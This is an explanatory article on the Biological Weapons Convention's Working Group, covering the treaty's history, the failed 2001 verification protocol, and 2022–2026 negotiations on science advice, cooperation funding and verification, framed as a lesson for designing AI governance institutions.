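# The Working Group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention as a model for building AI institutions step by step

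## The Biological Weapons Convention and the group set up to strengthen it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975, and was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Kiribati became its 189th member on 20 May 2025. Among the major weapons treaties, only the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention have more members, according to Trust & Verify (2025), a periodical on the monitoring of arms agreements. Inspectors check compliance with both of those treaties, but the BWC has no inspectors and no organisation of its own. In December 2022 its members created a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening it. Delegates have since been negotiating over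 a science advisory body, a cooperation fund and a forum for work on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether states keep their obligations.

### A ban on purposes

Under Article I, each member undertakes never to hold biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or any equipment designed to deliver them in war. Specialists call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion. Because the article applies this test instead of listing banned agents, the same flask of anthrax bacteria is lawful in a vaccine laboratory but unlawful in a weapons programme.

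The drafters had good reason to write the ban this way. A list of forbidden organisms would have hampered medicine, which needs some dangerous ones, and would have missed any agent engineered after 1972. But it also means that a breach depends on what people intend. Krasny (2024), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, compares the problem to criminal law, where intent is hard to prove until the suspect takes some concrete step. Measuring stocks does not help much either. Nuclear inspectors can check a state's uranium and plutonium against its records, but a few bacteria can multiply into a large stock within days. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, conclude that this method, known as material accountancy, will not work for biological weapons. Russia still proposes lists of pathogens and quantitative tests, which most Western governments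 reject.

### The institutions the Convention has

Roughly every five years, the states parties hold a Review Conference, where they make the Convention's main decisions, record agreed readings of its articles and set a programme of work until the next conference. The treaty also requires them to take account of new science. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference*, drew on interviews with officials and their own years in the negotiations, and found that no Review Conference had really carried out a systematic, in-depth scientific review. An annual Meeting of States Parties, which lasts three days in the current cycle, handles the budget and the work programme between Review Conferences. How much else it may decide is disputed.

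The convention's permanent staff is the Implementation Support Unit, created in 2006 within the Geneva branch of the United Nations disarmament office and funded by the states parties. It had three posts until 2022, when the states parties added a fourth that lasts only until 2027. The unit services meetings, helps governments write laws to carry out the treaty and collects their annual reports, but it has no power to investigate anyone. The corresponding body for chemical weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is much larger. It planned a regular budget of €87.6 million for 2025 (OPCW, 2024) to cover inspections of chemical plants and checks on the destruction of weapons, among other things. The International Atomic Energy Agency also sends inspectors to civilian nuclear facilities.

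A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself. Only Russia has lodged a formal complaint. In 2022 it alleged that the United States was doing biological weapons work in Ukraine, and the Council rejected the complaint.

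That leaves the confidence-building measures, yearly reports that states send to one another. The parties agreed on them in 1986 and last revised the forms in 2011. The reports cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, publication of research, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that by 1993 only 12 states had taken part in all seven rounds. Participation has since improved. CBW Events (2025), where the independent observer Richard Guthrie reports on the Convention's meetings, counted 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about three in five members.

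Submitting more returns does not necessarily provide more assurance. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) points to doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and to a lack of analysis of their contents. A government with a secret programme would leave it out of its return, and the system has no step for detecting the omission.

### Thirty years of trying to add verification

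The Soviet Union, one of the Convention's three depositaries (the governments that keep the treaty's official text), ran a large secret biological weapons programme from before the treaty until at least 1992. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak from the site and raised the outbreak with Moscow, but the Convention provided no inspectors to investigate. The matter stayed unresolved until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role in 1992.

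The second case was Iraq, whose biological weapons programme became an international concern after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In September 1991 the Third Review Conference set up a group of government experts, soon known as VEREX, to study verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint". VEREX met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. Its final *Report* (Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, 1993) identified 21 possible measures. Some can be carried out from a distance, such as satellite imagery and surveys of scientific publications. Others put people inside a facility to interview staff, take samples, audit records or monitor continuously. The experts assessed what each measure could reveal, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and trade secrets.

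The experts judged that combinations of measures would strengthen the Convention, but admitted that some of the techniques had technical shortcomings or depended on equipment that was not yet commercially available (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*).

A Special Conference considered the findings in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all states parties, to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. The group's mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint, was to propose measures that were reliable and cost-effective but intruded as little as possible, aims that are in tension. The group held 24 sessions from 1995 to 2001. Its draft protocol had four parts: definitions, better confidence-building measures, measures to promote compliance (the verification part), and help with the peaceful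 uses of biology, which developing countries wanted in return. From 1997 the delegates worked on a "rolling text", a shared draft that marked disputed wording with square brackets. The last version had more than 1,000 pairs of brackets.

In 2001 the chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to resolve them with his own compromise text. The United States rejected it in July, arguing that the arrangement would be ineffective, and the negotiations collapsed. The United States also wanted to protect secrets about its biodefence work, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would take commercial information.

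The American rejection ended the talks, but agreement was a long way off even without it. Revill, Borrie and Lennane, two of whom took part as diplomats, note that other major powers shared some of the American concerns and that most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification". In May 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states had called for a return to the rolling text, including its bracketed passages. The consensus rule still made a difference. CBW Events (2025) observes that without it the group could have carried on, as a number of delegates asked at the time.

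For the next two decades the states parties left verification off the agenda. They met every year to share experience on national laws, laboratory safety and disease outbreaks, and in 2006 they created the support unit. They could not agree on any outcome from the expert meetings they held between 2018 and 2021. According to Krasny, the new Working Group's discussion of verification in December 2023 was the first in a Convention meeting for more than 20 years.

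### The mandate of December 2022

The Ninth Review Conference, which created the Working Group, nearly ended without a result. Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, called it a cliffhanger. Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine had made a joint review of the treaty's articles impossible, and on the last day the president dropped that part of the document. Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), described the method as "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral", meaning that delegates removed what they could not agree on or handed it to the new group.

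What survived is in the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). It charges the Working Group with developing "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", on seven topics. At its first session, in March 2023, the group divided its time among them. Littlewood and Lentzos give the plan:

| Subject | Working days planned |
|---|---|
| Compliance and verification | 10 |
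| International cooperation and assistance under Article X | 8 |
| Scientific and technological developments | 8 |
| Assistance, response and preparedness after an attack (Article VII) | 7 |
| Confidence-building and transparency | 5 |
| National implementation | 5 |
| Organisational, institutional and financial arrangements | 4 |
| The two new mechanisms, two days each | 4 |
| All topics together | 4 |
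| Unfinished work and the report | 5 |

The two mechanisms in the table come from separate decisions. In paragraph 18 the conference decided to develop a mechanism to support cooperation under Article X, which covers peaceful uses of biology, "with a view to establishing" it. Paragraph 19 uses the same wording for a mechanism to review scientific developments and advise states parties on them. In both cases the Working Group must first make "appropriate recommendations". The two mechanisms were further along than everything else on the list because governments had already accepted in principle that they should exist. Verification, one of the seven topics, had no similar paragraph. In CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie pointed out that the conference had agreed on nothing of substance about how either mechanism would work, and wondered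 whether the same quarrels would simply move to the new group.

The conference allotted 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". The group missed that date. When its August 2026 session opened under Ambassador Frederico Meyer, its second Brazilian chair, it had used 50 days and had ten left, five of them in a final session set for 7 to 11 December 2026. The group must adopt its final report by consensus and submit it to the Tenth Review Conference, due no later than 2027, or to a special conference if states parties call one sooner. Because the group can only make recommendations, governments will have to agree a second time before anything in the report takes effect.

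### What consensus means

In this setting, consensus means that no state party objects, so a delegation that stays silent counts as agreeing. Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegations rarely get all they want, but can agree if each thinks a text's gains outweigh its losses. The rule therefore favors package deals, in which a government accepts a clause it dislikes to get one it needs. It also gives every member the same power to block agreement, however small its stake.

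In practice the Review Conferences decide matters of substance by consensus, although Rule 28 of the *Rules of Procedure of the Conference* allows a vote once all efforts at consensus have failed. The president must first defer the vote for 48 hours, and the proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the states taking part. Revill and colleagues found in their 2021 guide that the states parties had never used this option. The people they interviewed feared that a vote would split the membership. The timing also makes a vote difficult, because no president can say that every effort has failed until the last day, when fewer than 48 hours remain. The governments adopted these rules for the Working Group but added that it will work by consensus. The negotiators of the 1990s had been more willing to allow votes. A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group would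 have let members of the planned organisation settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority after a 24-hour delay.

A scientific consensus is a judgement about what is true, shared by most of the people who know the evidence, and it can survive a few dissenters. In diplomacy, by contrast, consensus is needed in order to act, and a single government can withhold it for any reason, including one that has nothing to do with biology. In 1993 the VEREX experts reached a scientific consensus on what 21 measures could and could not do. The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994) noted that governments now had their first opportunity to add political considerations to the experts' report. The American objection of 2001 rested partly on a technical claim, that the protocol would not work, but it was decisive without any panel of experts having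 to accept that claim.

People designing international institutions for AI look at this case because harmful uses of AI, like those of biology, are hard to tell from ordinary ones by counting equipment, and because a first agreement on AI may well consist, as the Convention did, of promises with little means of checking them. Through the Working Group, governments are trying to add those means piece by piece, half a century after the Convention, under a rule that lets any one of them block a decision.

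## The three bodies under negotiation: science advice, cooperation and verification

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), prepared by its chair, sets out plans for all three bodies. It contains draft decisions that a Review Conference could adopt to create a science mechanism and a cooperation mechanism. For verification, it recommends only more talks, in an open-ended working group. Delegates have been rewriting the draft since October 2025, marking passages yellow when they agree on them informally and green when they agree in a formal meeting. By the end of August 2026, 93.5 per cent of the text was yellow or green, according to CBW Events. Green text is not yet binding, because governments can go back on any passage if the report as a whole fails.

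### Science advice

The October 2025 draft gives the science mechanism two standing bodies and lets states parties add temporary groups when a question needs specialists.

| Part | Members | Meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state party that wants to nominate one | Four days a year | A broad review of the assigned topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Two meetings a year, three days each | A report with findings and recommendations |
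| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | As needed, for a limited time | Advice on one narrow question |

All of these bodies would advise and none could decide policy. Their members would serve as individuals, even though governments nominate them.

The design is a compromise between a small board and a forum open to all governments. A board can work quickly and write a coherent report, but most of the 189 states parties would have nobody on it. That matters to governments whose problems differ from those of the big scientific powers. Uganda has many disease outbreaks, and its delegate said in August 2026 that it would be shocking for experts to discuss matters affecting Uganda without countries like it being represented (United Nations transcript of the session's last meeting). An open forum would solve this, but it could easily turn into another diplomatic meeting.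 France warned against a body that merely repeated the national positions heard in the Working Group. Under the compromise, every government can send an expert to the Review Group, while a committee small enough to draft a text writes the detailed report. The drawback is that two bodies have to work through the same topics.

Choosing the committee is harder than it would be elsewhere because the Convention has no director-general to appoint its members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which also has a board of 25 scientists, leaves the appointments to its Director-General. Under a procedure that gained support in February 2026, governments would nominate candidates, the mechanism's chair would compile a list in consultation with them, and the Review Conference would adopt the list as a package. In CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026),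 Guthrie points out that the chair must draw up the list before the conference meets, but there will be no chair the first time because that conference has to create the mechanism. He sees a strong case for a one-off arrangement to start the process. Delegates also asked what would happen if the conference could not agree on the names.

On 21 August 2026 they agreed to fill vacancies from a reserve list, with states parties meeting informally, online if necessary, to avoid the cost of a formal session (United Nations). They have not yet agreed how to word the requirement for geographical and gender balance. Most of those who spoke wanted both in the text, but the United States wanted neither.

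Delegates also have not settled how to handle conflicts of interest. Under the paragraph they discussed on 18 August, members of the committee and of any temporary group would report activities that could affect their impartiality, or the appearance of it. The chair, Ambassador Meyer, asked what would happen if a scientist failed to disclose shares in a big biological company, and whether the others would blame the scientist or the nominating government. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* records the replies. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, said that such declarations are routine in science and not meant as punishment. Poland added that the chemical weapons board has a stronger rule and that no government had, to its knowledge, abused it. Russia wanted to drop the paragraph, arguing that the nominating government vouches for its expert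 and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block someone's work. India suggested making the declaration voluntary, which Panama thought would undermine the mechanism.

The October 2025 draft had answered Meyer's question by allowing the chair and vice-chairs to suspend or dismiss a member who broke a code of conduct. Germany told the meeting that delegates had since deleted wording on consequences. Britain proposed putting some back, so that the chair of the relevant body would review the membership of anyone who filed an inaccurate statement. The meeting ended without a decision. Guthrie, who has sat on advisory committees, thinks experts take declarations seriously because a false one could ruin their reputation. That is probably true of university scientists, but it is less reassuring about members from military laboratories, whom the October draft also allows, because their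 employers might prefer them to leave something out.

Delegates made more progress on how often the mechanism should report. Russia wanted the reports to go to the Review Conference, because Article XII of the Convention assigns the review of new science to it. Britain objected that advice from a body that "saves up five annual reports for a review conference" would have little value. On 19 August a small group led by Pakistan found a compromise in which the Review Group reports to states parties every year and the Review Conference receives a five-year compilation.

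Meyer had opened that session by mentioning recent reports of AI being used to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Delegates now hear about such work mostly through national presentations and side events. The programme from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, listed a 45-minute briefing by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on 20 August, before the day's negotiations.

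Under the new mechanism, the news would go through more steps. The Review Conference would choose a broad theme, perhaps AI and biology, and states parties would approve designed viruses as a topic under it. National experts in the Review Group would discuss the topic and write a first review, including any dissenting views. The Reporting Committee would then work on the harder questions, such as how much skill the design takes and whether companies that make DNA to order could recognise a dangerous sequence. If the committee lacked the right specialists, it could recommend a temporary group. In the October 2025 draft, states parties approve such a group by a silence procedure, so it goes ahead unless somebody objects. Delegates disagreed about this step in February 2026, but on 20 August they agreed on the paragraph on creating temporary groups. The group would normally need 60 days' notice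 to meet.

The committee's findings would then pass through the Review Group to the states parties. Commenting on an earlier version of this idea, Germany pointed out that the Review Group may be unable to consider the committee's report in time if the group meets first, as in the October draft. Unless delegates change the order of meetings, a finding could wait most of a year. A mechanism created in 2027 would deliver its first full compilation to the Review Conference of 2032.

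The general purpose criterion already covers agents that nobody has discovered yet, so the experts would not need to establish that a designed virus falls under the ban. Governments would gain a shared technical account on which to base national laws or new reporting requirements, but they would still have to agree on any joint response themselves.

Guthrie worries mainly that delegates are making the reporting rules too rigid. He argues that good advice depends on experts being able to tell officials they have asked the wrong question. He also found that only a handful of people in the room in February 2026 had taken part in the pre-2022 preparatory work on science advice, because diplomats change posts every few years.

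### Paying for cooperation

Article X gives states parties the right to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. The cooperation mechanism would provide some funding for this. Suppose a government wants to train laboratory staff to diagnose dangerous infections. Under the October 2025 draft, it would submit a proposal with its aims, timetable and budget, and the Implementation Support Unit would advise on the design. A Steering Group of 20 states parties would compare proposals at a four-day meeting each year. Members would not take part in discussions of their own country's requests. The group would also check that no other donor was already paying for the same work.

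The Steering Group would combine the chosen projects into one programme and send it to the Advisory Group, which is the Meeting of States Parties sitting under another name for up to a day. The Advisory Group could approve the programme only as a whole, which prevents a government from removing a rival's project. But if the Advisory Group works by consensus, a government that strongly dislikes one project could hold up all the others. After approval, the support unit would release money from a trust fund, and the recipient would publish a final report in a shared database.

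The mechanism has no guaranteed income. India reminded delegates in August 2026 that the discussion had begun with assessed contributions, which states parties must pay on a fixed scale. Delegates moved to voluntary contributions while seeking consensus. Under the October draft, the Review Conference would set a funding target and its president would hold a pledging conference, but nobody would be obliged to pledge.

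It therefore matters who may contribute to the fund. The European Union has helped pay for experts from developing countries to attend the negotiations, but it is not a state party. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute separately if the EU could not contribute. In the debate on 18 August, the United States was the only delegation to oppose opening the fund to donors other than states parties. Guthrie could not establish why, and thought the objection might reflect a change of national policy.

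Delegates also disagree about what large donors should get in return. In the October draft, a government or international organisation that supplies at least 10 per cent of the target may send an observer to the Steering Group, with a right to speak. For foundations and companies the threshold is 20 per cent. Some delegations fear this gives funders too much influence, while others think donors will stay away if they cannot see how the group spends their money. Russia objects more generally to observers addressing meetings. India suggested seating donors that are not states parties in the larger Advisory Group. South Africa and Canada ran the consultations together, and South Africa reported on 21 August that they had found no consensus on these paragraphs.

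Recipients would also pay a share of each project's cost. A 2024 paper put this share at 15 per cent. The October 2025 draft lowered it to 5 per cent for the least developed countries and small island states and 10 per cent for everyone else, and let them provide up to half of that in goods or services. On a project costing $200,000, a least developed country would contribute $10,000 instead of $30,000. The draft only "encourages" these payments, but the contribution must arrive before the fund pays out and may count when the Steering Group chooses projects. Delegates adopted a revised cost-sharing paragraph in February 2026, after India consulted on the text.

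Delegations have also not settled how far the Advisory Group should go beyond approving projects. On 20 August 2026 India and Norway proposed that the group discuss obstacles to cooperation and receive national reports, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The next day delegations were still divided over whether the group "may", "should" or "will" produce a factual report of its own. The wording matters because some delegations want to use the discussion to challenge sanctions and export controls.

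### Why inspectors cannot count germs

Verification is technically harder than either of the other two tasks. Material accountancy, the nuclear inspectors' method, rests on a sum:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the amount of plutonium unaccounted for is well above the measurement error, somebody has to explain it. This accounting method works because plutonium does not multiply and a bomb takes kilograms of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses eight kilograms as its threshold.

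Comparing a laboratory's stock with its records cannot show whether someone has taken bacteria, because bacteria multiply. A population that doubles every *T* hours grows from *N* cells to *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* hours. At one doubling every half-hour, a single cell would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if it had enough food and space. A technician could therefore remove a sample too small to notice and grow it somewhere else while the records still balanced. Even a small shortfall would be little evidence of theft, since laboratories routinely kill cultures and cells die in storage. The same problem applies to viruses, which multiply in host cells, and to many toxins, which do not reproduce but are made by organisms that do.

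A weapons programme also does not need to draw on a declared stock. Anthrax bacteria live in soil in many parts of the world, and laboratories can build some viruses from synthetic DNA. A government can also keep a small seed stock and produce the bulk of an agent only when it wants to use it, so an incriminating quantity may not exist when inspectors arrive.

Quantity is still a useful clue, since no vaccine laboratory needs tonnes of dried anthrax spores. But inspectors must ask whether an amount makes sense for the work a site claims to do. They would compare the site's equipment, staff, records and samples with its declared purpose. Samples alone would rarely be enough, because a laboratory that studies a pathogen would normally contain traces of it. The decisive evidence is often in production records or biodefence research, which companies and governments most want to protect.

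### What the verification group would do

Guthrie reported in February 2026 that delegates clearly agreed on setting up an open-ended working group on verification. Under the October 2025 draft, the group would study on-site and remote methods, mandatory declarations, ways to investigate an alleged breach, and the effect of new technology on all of these. It would also examine how measures work in combination. For example, inspectors can use a declaration to decide what to look for during a visit, then check whether the declaration was true. The draft encourages governments to run practice inspections with industry and report the results, which would give the group more recent evidence than the VEREX studies of the early 1990s.

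On 21 August 2026, delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on part of this agenda. The compromise follows the structure of Article I, so the group would discuss prohibited activities first, then agents and toxins, including their quantities, and then equipment and means of delivery. Because the list stays close to wording that governments accepted in 1972, it does not prescribe what the experts should conclude.

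The compromise does not commit anyone to a particular measure. Some delegations say that only legally binding verification can work, while others would add voluntary steps to the binding ones. A voluntary visit can show that a willing government is open, but a government with something to hide can decline it. Delegates have also argued about which obligations to verify. In February the United States proposed focusing on Articles I and II, the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Others wanted to include further prohibitions, and some wanted "all provisions of the Convention", which would include the promises of cooperation under Article X.

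The timetable is slow. The October draft put 20 meeting days a year in brackets and left the years blank. The group's report would contain only recommendations. The group would adopt it by consensus and send it to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, unless states parties called a special conference earlier.

The October 2025 draft also leaves open who would carry out any verification that governments eventually accept. In 2024 the United States and six co-sponsors submitted a paper on an implementation organisation for the Convention. Such an organisation could start by running the science and cooperation mechanisms and take on verification later, if states parties agreed to any. The draft does not create one, but recommends that governments keep exploring options and would enlarge the Implementation Support Unit in the meantime.

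### An AI system for verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by developing an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The obvious objection is that no tool can substitute for a verification regime, and states have not agreed on one.

AI could help with some of the work. A model can read far more scientific papers, procurement notices and satellite images than a staff of four can, and compare them with what governments declare. It could flag an institute that publishes on a dangerous pathogen but is missing from its country's yearly return. None of this needs a new treaty as long as the material is public. But a government that ran such a system alone would be doing intelligence analysis, and other governments would have little reason to accept its findings.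 They would want to know who had trained the model, what data it had used and how they could contest a result.

If ten of 20,000 biological facilities hid weapons work, a system that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 210 suspects, some 200 of them innocent. These figures are invented, but any search for something very rare has the same problem with false alarms. Somebody would have to visit those facilities or question their staff, and the Convention gives nobody the right to do so.

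The objection is therefore right about replacement, but the technology can still be useful. The United States and Germany took a more modest position at a side event in August 2026. According to the programme, the panel would discuss near-term practical uses of AI, and further possibilities once models were more mature and the necessary data more available. Models are improving very quickly, but better models will not produce the missing data. A plant's production records become available only if its government agrees to share them, and during the same week the United States was raising questions about references to legally binding measures. The open-ended working group could negotiate terms for sharing such records, since its draft agenda includes technologies that might make new verification measures possible.

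## How the consensus rule has moved and blocked the negotiations

Governments in the Working Group disagree about both how to strengthen the Convention and how to word the report. At the end of 2024, Littlewood and Lentzos sorted the governments into three camps they called traditional, pragmatic and incremental.

China, Iran and Russia take the traditional approach of seeking a single legally binding verification treaty, much like the protocol that failed in 2001. The best argument for this, though not one that Littlewood and Lentzos make, is that wealthy countries mostly want science advice and better reporting. Once they have those, they may see little reason to come back and negotiate binding inspections, or the technology sharing that developing countries want in return. A treaty would also give every member the same duties. But the three governments want different things from a treaty.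 Iran cares most about technology transfer and sanctions, China wants to see how much of the work from the 1990s is still usable, and Russia wants agreed definitions and lists.

A larger and more varied group takes the pragmatic approach of working out useful measures first and settling their legal form later. Many of these governments would like a treaty but do not insist on one. Denmark, Malawi, Panama and Singapore, for example, joined several others in a paper on verification, cutting across the regional blocs that used to obstruct agreement. Their position makes sense because delegates did not discuss verification for two decades, and it is hard to decide whether inspections should be compulsory before knowing what inspectors would do. The risk is that governments keep exploring options and never reach the question of legal form, which divides them.

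The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union favour the incremental approach of strengthening the Convention through separate partial steps. They accept some binding rules. The United States proposed turning the confidence-building measures into compulsory declarations, and the EU wanted special inspections for serious suspicions. They also count work outside the Convention, such as that of the Global Partnership, a group of donor governments that has launched more than 311 projects worth over $1.6 billion since 2016. The advantage is that willing governments can start now, without waiting for every government to agree. However, a government with a secret weapons programme can stay out of every step that might expose it.

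The package now under negotiation consists of incremental steps, but governments have to accept it as a whole and by consensus, as they would a comprehensive treaty. It therefore loses much of the speed that makes partial steps attractive.

### The plan that Russia stopped

The group discussed the topics one at a time in its early sessions. By late 2024 delegates had spent more time on cooperation and science than on verification, and the mechanisms for the first two were well advanced. Many governments wanted to adopt them at a Special Conference in 2025 instead of waiting for the 2027 Review Conference. The chair, Ambassador Meyer, circulated a draft decision on 8 December 2024.

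Russia halted the plan on the second-last evening of that session. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), Russia put forward a reading of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters did not share. The disruption was so great that delegates did not try to adopt the usual procedural report. Thirty-nine governments, including the United States, then submitted a paper setting out their own reading. By past practice, a Special Conference could not have adopted anything without consensus, so the number of supporters did not help.

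Guthrie thought that Russia was using procedural objections to prevent discussion of substance, whereas Iran's objections had long been substantive. A more charitable explanation is that the objections were meant to preserve leverage, since adopting the mechanisms early would have given many governments what they most wanted and left verification for later. Iran said in August 2025 that the group should treat all parts of its mandate equally. Supporters of early adoption could reply that the 2022 conference had already decided to develop the two mechanisms but had made no such decision about verification.

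In December 2025 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that if governments did not agree that month, they would probably not begin carrying out the recommendations until 2028 at the earliest.

### The missed deadline

After the Special Conference plan failed, Meyer tried to build agreement on the other topics. In July 2025 he circulated a "rolling text" of possible measures, leaving the mechanisms for separate talks. Its longest section was on verification. Delegates discussed the text in August and were broadly positive. The session ran ahead of schedule because they repeatedly had nothing more to say.

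Progress slowed in December, when the delegates had to agree on exact wording. Meyer brought a 29-page draft and asked for comments paragraph by paragraph. On the third day, the delegates covered about a page and a half in six hours. By Friday evening they had just reached page 21, and the group had missed its 2025 target.

Meyer had some success limiting the power of lone objectors by refusing, at Canada's suggestion, any amendment that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto – this is not the Security Council," he told the room. The practice saved time but worked only if the lone delegation accepted it, because that delegation could still refuse to adopt the final report.

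The consensus rule could also work against governments that wanted the talks to succeed. Germany tried to amend a reference by Kazakhstan to an "international agency for biological security" and found no support. The next day the same wording came up in another section, and Germany tried again, this time with support from Kazakhstan and others. Meyer still refused because he did not want to set a precedent for reopening agreed text.

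Russia spoke more often than any other delegation that week. Guthrie, who was in the room, could not tell whether it was trying to improve the report or to stall. The consensus rule makes both possible, since a government that wants to avoid blame for blocking a text can keep discussing it until time runs out.

The annual Meeting of States Parties followed on 15 December. Russia objected to how observers might take part, as it had in 2023 and 2024, and delegates could not adopt rules of procedure. They took only the formal decisions needed for the next year's meetings and ended the meeting on the first day. Meyer used the room and interpreters, which the states parties had already paid for, to hold informal consultations, though Belgium pointed out that its experts had gone home.

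### What the coloured text means

Most of the yellow text in the draft comes from these informal talks. Turning it green in a formal session does not bind anyone, because delegates accept green passages only *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later accept the whole report. Even if they accept the report, governments can reopen the wording at the Review Conference.

The chair and the secretariat have given several figures for the share of text agreed, but they do not all count the same thing. These are the figures in CBW Events' reports for 2025 and those for 2026:

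| Date | Share of text | Colours counted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About 50% | Green |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Green and yellow |
| 11 February 2026 | About 70% | Green |
| 13 February 2026 | 75% | Green and yellow |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Green |
| End of August 2026 | 93.5% | Green and yellow |

The three-point difference between the last two figures does not show a rise over the August session, because the first figure leaves out yellow text and the second includes it. The comparable figures are 75 per cent in mid-February and 93.5 per cent at the end of August. Most of that gain came from monthly informal talks between the two sessions and from small groups that met in August.

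Such a group had helped at the February session. Delegates had been stuck on four related paragraphs, which covered matters such as databases for offering and requesting assistance, because some governments wanted the text to list their own offers and others wanted it short. Husham Ahmed, a Pakistani diplomat, took the dispute out of the main room and came back with a version that he said left everyone "equally unhappy". Delegates adopted the four paragraphs together two days later.

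When the August session opened, Meyer expected to turn the yellow text green quickly, but one delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others then objected to more. According to CBW Events, he asked why governments sent people to informal consultations if they could not accept the results. He closed the meeting early and told delegates to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

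Governments go back on informal agreements for ordinary reasons. The delegate in a small meeting may not have final authority. In February, for example, the French delegation was still waiting for instructions from Paris on the four paragraphs. Some governments were probably also bargaining, because a government that accepts a paragraph early has less to trade later, although in theory it can withdraw its agreement.

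Most of the yellow text turned green on the first reading, and Meyer then sent the remaining disputes to small groups. On 21 August one group settled the whole section on confidence-building measures, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time. But several groups met at once, and some smaller delegations, which often had only one person available, said privately that they could not follow them all.

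It is also hard to tell from the percentages how much the report would change. Delegates can reach consensus by reusing words that governments have accepted before, which mostly leaves governments' commitments unchanged. In December 2025 the discussion of national laws produced nothing stronger than earlier meetings had. A disputed paragraph on restricting transfers of biological materials and equipment turned green in August only after delegates rewrote it to recall what previous Review Conferences had said.

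### Disputes that hold up the package

The two mechanisms are separate bodies, but neither is likely to pass without the other. Guthrie reports that political links between them have grown over the years, and delegates now reorder paragraphs to make the two plans match. Governments that care mainly about security therefore have a reason to support cooperation, and those that care mainly about development have a reason to support science advice. But a quarrel over who may donate to the cooperation fund can also delay the science body, even though that body does not use the fund.

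In August Meyer set three other subjects aside so that they would not delay the rest. Guthrie considers sanctions and export controls probably the hardest. Article X promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, while Article III forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. If an exporting country refuses to sell one to a vaccine institute, the buyer may see a breach of Article X, especially when its political rivals can easily get the same machine. The seller may suspect a hidden use and feel bound by Article III to refuse, but not want to reveal the intelligence behind its suspicion. Both have a reasonable case, and the Convention has no body to judge between them.

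India and Norway led the consultations on this dispute. One of them described the room for agreement as "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". They made some progress. But in September, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by staff of NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, still described transfer controls as deeply contested.

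Meyer also set aside the question of how far the new bodies should work by consensus. For science advice, a fairly easy answer is to let the experts report their disagreements. Many delegations that had asked for consensus reports said they could accept this. The question is harder for the working group on verification, which would have to recommend measures for governments to adopt. Those who insist on consensus there argue that international cooperation depends on every state's consent. Others fear creating another forum that one government can stop. Guthrie noticed that the few delegations pressing hardest for consensus included some that had recently blocked it.

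The remaining subject was whether the annual meeting could take decisions. Some governments maintain that only a Review Conference can, while others say it can delegate decisions to the annual meeting. In August 2025 someone asked why the same states, which meet every year, should be able to decide only once every five years. Delegation has a precedent. The 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a work programme, so it passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one. Without such delegation, a failure to agree on the science committee's members could leave the committee idle until the next Review Conference.

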